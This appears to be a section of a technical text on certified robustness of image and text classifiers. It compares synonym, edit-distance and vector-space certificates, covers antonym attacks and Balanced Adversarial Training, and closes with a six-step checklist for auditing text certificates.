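A certificate can also cover a single transformation, such as rotation up to a given angle. Smoothing then adds noise to the angle instead of the pixels. Two successive rotations equal one rotation by the sum of their angles, so the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives a certified range in degrees. With noise of 10 degrees, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the range is about 23 degrees in either direction. For real images, the proof must also allow for the small errors from recomputing pixel values after each rotation.

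A certificate over a range of transformations, such as rotations, can cover large changes to many pixels. A norm ball around a digit can't include these changes if every input in it must have the same label. The certificate provides no protection against other changes, such as a rotation combined with noise. It also assumes that the label stays the same throughout the range, and whoever picks the range is responsible for that assumption. For example, a 6 rotated by 20 degrees is still a 6, but at 180 degrees it becomes a 9.

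People can check this assumption far more thoroughly than they can for a norm ball. A range of 23 degrees either way contains only 47 whole-degree rotations of a digit, so a labeller can look at all of them.

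## Checking and repairing text classifiers

A text certificate is easier to audit than an image certificate because even the smallest edit visibly adds, removes or replaces a character. A labeller can read the changed sentence, and at the smallest radius a program can list every possible change. Researchers mainly certify text classifiers over two kinds of perturbation set. One contains every version of a text that swaps words for listed synonyms, so the true label can change only if a listed word doesn't fit. The other contains every text within a fixed number of edits, which may change the true label by inserting the word "not".

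### Certificates over lists of synonyms

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) gave each word up to eight substitutes, chosen from its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words). Other researchers had adjusted these vectors to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues used a language model to remove substitutes that made the sentence much less likely. The attacker may change every word at once. Ten words with four substitutes each allow almost ten million versions of a text, and the median film review in IMDB, a standard collection labelled positive or negative, has 10^31 possible versions.

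There are too many versions to test one by one, so Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation. For each word, they find the smallest box that contains the vectors of the word and its substitutes. If "best" has the vector (0.9, 0.2) and its only substitute, "better", has (0.7, 0.3), the box runs from 0.7 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.3 in the second. The remaining steps are the same as for images. Their best network had a certified accuracy of 74.2% on 1,000 IMDB reviews, close to its 75.0% accuracy under a search attack. An ordinary network of the same design scored 7.9% under that attack. The protection lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

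Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, adapted randomized smoothing to synonym swaps, so their certificate works for any network design. Their program makes noisy copies of a text by replacing each word with a random entry from that word's noise list, and the classifier votes on the copies. The noise list holds up to 100 words and is wider than the synonym list that the certificate covers. Two synonyms have mostly the same noise list, so swapping one for the other hardly affects the noisy copies. Let q_i be the smallest share of its noise list that word i has in common with any of its synonyms. No combination of synonym swaps can then change a class's share of the votes by more than

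1 − q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n.

The prediction is certified if the winning class leads the runner-up by more than twice the maximum change in vote share, which is one minus the product of the q_i. Suppose ten words in a sentence have synonyms and q_i is 0.97 for each. The product is 0.737, so vote shares can change by at most 0.263, and any lead above 0.526 is enough. A prediction that wins the vote 80% to 20% has a lead of 0.6, so it is certified.

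With BERT, a pretrained language model, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. Without SAFER, BERT classified 91% of unaltered reviews correctly, but only 20.1% of reviews altered by an attack.

A synonym list fits the task better than a norm ball because it allows many harmless changes at once and is meant to exclude antonyms. But the lists overlap, so a chain of synonyms can connect words with very different meanings. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary are linked in a single group, which contains both "good" and "bad". They used this count to reject a simpler defence that treats all linked words as the same word.

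Chains of permitted word swaps also limit what certificates can achieve. If a chain leads from "good" to "bad", replacing the adjective one step at a time turns "a good film" into "a bad film", and a correct classifier has to change its answer at some step. At that step, one of the two sentences is a permitted version of the other, so the other can't have a certificate. Unless the language model blocks that swap, no classifier can be both correct and certified on every sentence in the chain.

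SAFER builds its noise lists from such chains. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) criticizes this kind of noise for connecting unrelated words, and reports that SAFER gained some robustness only when its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82%. Accuracy also fell when Ye and colleagues raised the limit on the noise lists from 100 words to 1,000. On unaltered reviews it dropped from 88.1% to 67.5%, and the gap between it and certified accuracy shrank from 6.9 points to 2.4. At the higher limit, synonyms have almost identical noise lists, so nearly every correct answer receives a certificate, but the classifier can no longer distinguish many words it needs to tell apart.

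### Whether listed synonyms keep the label

Jia and colleagues based their lists on those of an attack program, GeneticAttack, whose developers had reported that people still gave the altered texts their original labels. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) instead asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes made by GeneticAttack and a similar program, TextFooler, preserved the passage's meaning. They proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the standard. GeneticAttack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28.

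In one example, TextFooler changed the description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. Under the attack's success criterion, this is a fickle error, meaning that the prediction changed although the true label did not. But many readers would probably also label the new version negative. A classifier with a certificate covering both versions would have to label the second one positive too.

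The low rating for GeneticAttack does not directly apply to the certified lists, because GeneticAttack could replace the same word several times, moving further from the original at each step. Jia and colleagues allow only one replacement per word, chosen from the original word's list, to prevent this drift. But small shifts in many words can still add up. In one of their examples, a review with 15 changed words, "The creature looked very cheesy" became "The creature seemed supremely dorky".

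Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed people single word swaps from four attacks, along with the surrounding words, and asked whether each swap preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5 on a scale of 1 to 7, and the other three attacks did worse, down to 3% for BAE. Most attacks change several words. If each swap is acceptable with probability 0.24, three swaps are all acceptable with probability 0.24³, or 1.4%. Using this kind of calculation, they estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

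That estimate assumes that the swaps in one text are independent, and it measures how often attacks change a text's meaning rather than its true label. Replacing "film" with "documentary" changes what a sentence means but not whether the review is positive, so the share of attacks that change the true label must be lower, perhaps much lower.

*Double Perturbation* (2021) tested whether synonym swaps change a text's true label. For 100 successful attacks, annotators judged the sentiment of texts before and after the swap. They judged it unchanged for 85% of the original texts and for 71% of the altered versions that the program had built to be vulnerable to the swap. The paper concludes that most swaps are harmless. Ordinary annotator disagreement may explain some of the remaining 15% and 29%, but even a small share of real label changes matters for a certificate. If 20% of IMDB reviews had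 a permitted version with a different true label, SAFER's certified accuracy of 87.35% would imply a proven obstinate error for at least 7% of reviews.

Many bad swaps come from words with several meanings. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang (2022) found that four common substitution methods often produce ungrammatical sentences or change the meaning. One reason is that programs using WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, ignore which sense a word has in the sentence. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the whole race of human kind", where a swap can turn "race" into "competition".

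Raising the similarity threshold removes many bad swaps. Morris and colleagues measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two word vectors, where 1 means the same direction. Hauser and colleagues report that Morris's team needed a threshold of 0.90 before people agreed on average that the meaning was the same. SAFER's lists use 0.8, but with somewhat different vectors, so the two thresholds are only roughly comparable. With stricter thresholds and a grammar check, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. A certificate over stricter lists would cover fewer texts, but its claim would be true for a larger share of them.

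### Certificates over a number of edits

Synonym certificates do not cover added or deleted words. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) certifies every text within a given edit distance of the input, where edit distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. The method deletes each word of a text with probability p, runs a classifier on the remaining words, and repeats this thousands of times to collect votes.

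If someone replaces r words, the program deletes all of them with probability p^r, and the original and altered texts then leave the same remainder. No vote share can therefore change by more than 1 − p^r, so the prediction stays the same as long as the winner's lead is more than twice that amount. The paper proves that the same radius holds for insertions and deletions. With p = 0.9 and a lead of 0.9, the certificate covers five edits, because 2 × (1 − 0.9^5) = 0.82. Six edits would require a lead of 0.94, and seven can't be certified even if the vote is unanimous.

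The table gives the median certified radius for four of their five datasets, using RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT.

| Task | Average length in words | Deletion probability | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Median radius in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 0.8 | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 0.9 | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 0.9 | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 385 | 0.95 | 92.1% | 8 |

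A single edit can reverse the sentiment of a short review. Inserting "not" makes "I would recommend this film" negative, and replacing "good" with "bad" does the same to "a good film". A certificate of radius 1 on either sentence therefore proves an obstinate error, in which the classifier keeps its label although the true label has changed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks. They note that sentiment may depend on one adjective, whereas detecting fake news usually relies on features of the whole text. They also suggest that sensitivity to words such as "not" may explain why smoothing reduced accuracy most on IMDB, where the undefended network scored 93.5%.

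The deletion method makes this insensitivity unavoidable. With p = 0.9, "not" survives in only a tenth of the noisy copies, so inserting it can shift a vote share by at most 10 points. A two-class classifier can therefore label both a sentence and its negation correctly only if the original sentence's correct class gets less than 60% of the votes. If that class gets more, the prediction is certified for at least one edit, and the classifier is certain to mislabel the negation.

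The problem is smaller for long texts. One "not" rarely reverses a review of 231 words, and two extra words rarely turn spam into legitimate mail. The large radii in the table are also for the tasks where single words matter least. A developer can use this pattern to decide which texts to certify, for instance by excluding reviews of one or two sentences.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) increases the deletion probability with the length of the text, so that about the same number of words survives. For example, about 23 words remain whether a 230-word text loses 90% of its words or a 920-word text loses 97.5%. Two versions of this method raised the average certified radius by more than 50%, and the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. The paper calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for preserving meaning, but there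 is no evidence that the true labels of the extra texts are unchanged.

### Single characters and word vectors

Edit distance can also count characters, and is then usually called Levenshtein distance. One replacement turns "I can now recommend it" into "I can not recommend it". *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) adapts Lipschitz-bounded networks to such edits by limiting how much one edit can change the scores. As with images, the certified radius can then be computed from the winning class's lead in a single run of the network. On AG-News, certified accuracy was 38.8% at one edit and 13.9% at two.

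So far the method works only for convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring characters through fixed patterns. It does not cover transformers, the design behind BERT and current language models. The certified networks are also not very accurate. The best one correctly classified 70% of unaltered texts from SST-2, a collection of short film-review excerpts.

One of the paper's experiments shows how misleading certified accuracy can be on this task. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared their method with a penalty on sensitivity during training. On separate SST-2 texts, their network had an accuracy of 62.8% and a certified accuracy of 7.3% at one edit. The network with the strongest penalty had an accuracy of 56.2% and a certified accuracy of 55.7%. Its certified accuracy is far higher, but always giving the more common answer would also score about 55.7%. They describe such networks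 as close to constant, and a network that barely responds to its input would miss almost every negation.

Certificates can also cover small changes to the word vectors instead of the words. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) studies small classifiers that flag harmful text before a language model responds. The classifier reads one word vector at a time and updates an internal state by multiplying it by a matrix A and adding the new word's contribution. If the absolute values in each row of A sum to less than 1, uncertainty from earlier words shrinks at each step. With a largest row sum of 0.9, the total uncertainty never exceeds ten times what one word adds. Training for this condition raised the certified share of a toxic-comment dataset from 41% to 59%. The proof applies to a simple linear classifier, not to the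 jailbreak detector in the same paper.

A radius in vector space is hard to interpret for text until someone has checked which words it covers, and Thapliyal notes that this requires a separate calibration. If the radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other word, the certificate covers only the original text. If it is large enough to include synonyms, it may also include antonyms, because words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. Jia et al. and Ye et al. used adjusted vectors to avoid this problem.

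### Antonym attacks on networks trained with synonyms

Chen and colleagues tested whether training networks to resist synonym swaps makes them miss changes that alter the correct label. They used two sentence-pair tasks. In MNLI, the network predicts whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In QQP, it predicts whether two questions from Quora are duplicates.

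BERT and RoBERTa were trained for 15 epochs with SAFER's random synonym swaps, then attacked in two ways. The synonym attack succeeds if the prediction changes. The antonym attack, which replaces a single word using WordNet, succeeds if the prediction stays the same. In one MNLI pair, which says that employers are still driving, the antonym attack changed "employers" to "employee" in the second sentence only. BERT still answered with 99.5% confidence that the second sentence followed from the first.

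The table gives the success rates of both attacks, so lower is better. A2T is a form of ordinary adversarial training that uses an attack needing less computation, according to the documentation of TextAttack, a software library for testing language models. The last column shows Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT), the remedy Chen and colleagues propose.

| Task and network | Attack | Normal training | A2T | SAFER | BAT (triplet) |
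|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | antonym | 57.5% | 56.5% | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| | synonym | 36.6% | 21.7% | 10.6% | 25.7% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | antonym | 55.9% | 56.8% | 67.2% | 33.0% |
| | synonym | 30.9% | 19.8% | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| QQP, BERT | antonym | 44.9% | 36.3% | 50.1% | 16.2% |
| | synonym | 21.2% | 14.7% | 4.8% | 15.7% |
| QQP, RoBERTa | antonym | 40.5% | 42.4% | 46.1% | 13.0% |
| | synonym | 18.9% | 13.0% | 4.9% | 16.9% |

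In all four cases, SAFER training cut the success rate of synonym attacks by at least two thirds and raised that of antonym attacks by 5 to 11 percentage points. Most of these figures are averages of three runs, and the antonym increases are larger than the variation between runs. BERT showed the same pattern on two further datasets, although on one of them, SNLI, the antonym success rate rose only from 69.9% to 72.1%. Smaller training batches made networks more resistant to synonym attacks and more vulnerable to antonym attacks.

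Accuracy on unaltered texts hardly revealed the change. For BERT on MNLI, it was 84.0% after normal training and 83.8% after SAFER.

### How far the antonym results go

Chen and colleagues attribute the trade-off to distance-oracle misalignment, but the link is weaker than it is for digits. The antonyms come from WordNet, while SAFER's certificate covers a separate synonym list that is meant to exclude them. An antonym swap changes few words and may also be close to the original in vector distance, but it may not be in the certified set. The experiment measures how the trained networks respond to attacks, and it does not show that any SAFER certificate covers a label change.

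It also means that a network could in principle keep its label for every listed synonym and still change it for every antonym. By contrast, when a norm ball extends beyond the label-change distance, a certificate forces an error. The rise in antonym errors seems to be a side effect of the training. Training a network to give the same label after many random swaps plausibly makes it less sensitive to individual words in general. A network could also learn to ignore antonyms if some were included in the synonym lists by mistake. Counting the WordNet antonyms in those lists would test this, but Chen and colleagues do not report a count.

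The results for A2T support the view that the trade-off depends on the method. A2T made synonym attacks less successful in every case, while the success rate of antonym attacks rose slightly in two cases, fell slightly in one and fell by almost 9 points in another. But A2T protected less well against synonym attacks than SAFER did, so the trade-off might appear only with stronger protection.

The results for negation were also mixed. Chen and colleagues added "not" to a verb or removed "not" from one, and measured, as SAFER training progressed, how often the network's prediction stayed the same. They found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

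Chen and colleagues assumed that replacing a word with its antonym changes the label, and they report no human labels for the altered pairs. They tried to make the assumption plausible by attacking only duplicate questions in QQP and leaving out MNLI pairs where neither sentence bears on the other. They admit the assumption can still fail. For example, if the first sentence is "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", changing "great" to "bad" does not affect whether "we should have some outdoor activities" follows.

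This matters more than ordinary labelling noise because the attack searches for swaps that leave the prediction unchanged. A perfect network would keep its answer exactly when a swap doesn't change the true label, and the attack would count every such swap as a success. Trying the most important words first reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so the true rate of obstinate errors is probably lower than the table suggests. Some of the increase after SAFER training may even consist of correct answers, if the network has become steadier on antonym swaps that don't change the label.

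BERT and RoBERTa are also small and old by current standards. Larger language models may handle antonyms much better, so developers should measure the effect on their own network rather than rely on these percentages.

### Balanced Adversarial Training

BAT trains a network with both kinds of swap. For each training text x, the program makes one version with synonyms, x_syn, and one with an antonym, x_ant. It then compares the network's internal representations of the three texts. Here d is a distance based on the cosine of the angle between two representations, which runs from 0 to 1, and m is a margin. Chen and colleagues tried two losses, each added to the ordinary classification loss:

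pairwise loss = α d(x, x_syn) + β max(0, m − d(x, x_ant)),

triplet loss = λ max(0, d(x, x_syn) + m − d(x, x_ant)).

Both losses are lower when the network places the synonym version close to the original and the antonym version far from it. The weights α, β and λ set the strength of each part.

Suppose a network places the synonym version at distance 0.3 and the antonym version at 0.2, so the sentence with the opposite meaning is closer. With m = 1 and λ = 1, the triplet loss is 0.3 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.1. If training moves the distances to 0.1 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.3. With α = 1 and β = 1.2, the weights that worked best for BERT on MNLI, the pairwise loss falls from 1.26 to 0.34.

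Chen and colleagues got the best results with a margin of 1. At that margin, the maximum in each loss has no effect as long as distances stay between 0 and 1, so the two losses differ only in their weights. This may be why they perform similarly. For BERT on MNLI, 35.5% of antonym attacks and 26.7% of synonym attacks succeeded with the pairwise loss, compared with 34.3% and 25.7% with the triplet loss.

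Both attacks succeeded less often with BAT than with normal training in every case in the table, and accuracy on unaltered texts stayed about the same. But BAT protects against synonyms much less well than SAFER, and somewhat less well than A2T. For BERT on MNLI, BAT protects better than SAFER overall when more than about 34% of attacks use antonyms and the rest use synonyms. If the share using antonyms is s, the attack success rate is 34.3s + 25.7(1 − s) percent with BAT and 63.3s + 10.6(1 − s) percent with SAFER.

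The gain against antonyms may not extend to other label changes. BAT trains on swaps from the same WordNet antonyms that the test uses, so the network could learn to react to those word pairs without learning to recognise opposites more generally. The results for BAT do not include the negation attack. The loss also doesn't use the new label; it only pushes the representations apart, even when the swap leaves the label unchanged. Training on human-relabelled digits avoided that problem by giving each altered image its correct class.

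The method has so far been tested only on sentence-pair tasks, where one antonym often breaks the relationship between the two sentences. Chen and colleagues also tried a toxicity dataset, but almost every attack that added toxic words succeeded on the available models, so there was no trade-off to measure.

BAT does not provide a certificate, but SAFER's voting procedure works with any classifier. A developer could therefore apply it to a network trained with BAT and measure certified accuracy over the synonym list. The antonyms are supposed to lie outside that list, so the network could in principle do well on both tests. Chen and colleagues did not try this combination.

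### Auditing a text certificate

An auditor can check a text certificate in six steps.

1. Record exactly which texts the certificate covers. For synonyms, this means the full lists, the similarity threshold and the number of words that may change. For edit distance, it means the radius, the permitted kinds of edit, and whether the radius counts words or characters. For word vectors, find out which actual words lie within the radius.
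2. Search the covered set for likely label changes. In a synonym list, start with the words that decide the task, such as adjectives in film reviews, and look for wrong senses, antonyms and weaker or stronger terms. For edit distance, insert and remove "not", swap antonyms, and change numbers or names where they matter.
3. For a radius of one character, let a program list every edit and keep those that produce another real word. A text in SST-2 can have up to 33,742 versions one edit away, but most contain an obvious misspelling, and only a few will resemble the change from "now" to "not".
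4. Have several people label the remaining texts without seeing the originals, with the same safeguards as for digits. Ask the task's own question, such as "is this review positive or negative?" A question about similarity is not a substitute, since Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ.
5. As with images, run the certification method on the originals of all relabelled texts to count the proven obstinate errors. Report these by text length, because short texts are easier to reverse.
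6. Test antonyms and negations outside the covered set as well, again with human labels, and compare the results with those of the same network after normal training. A rise in missed label changes shows that the training has made the network less sensitive to meaning, even if every certificate is correct.
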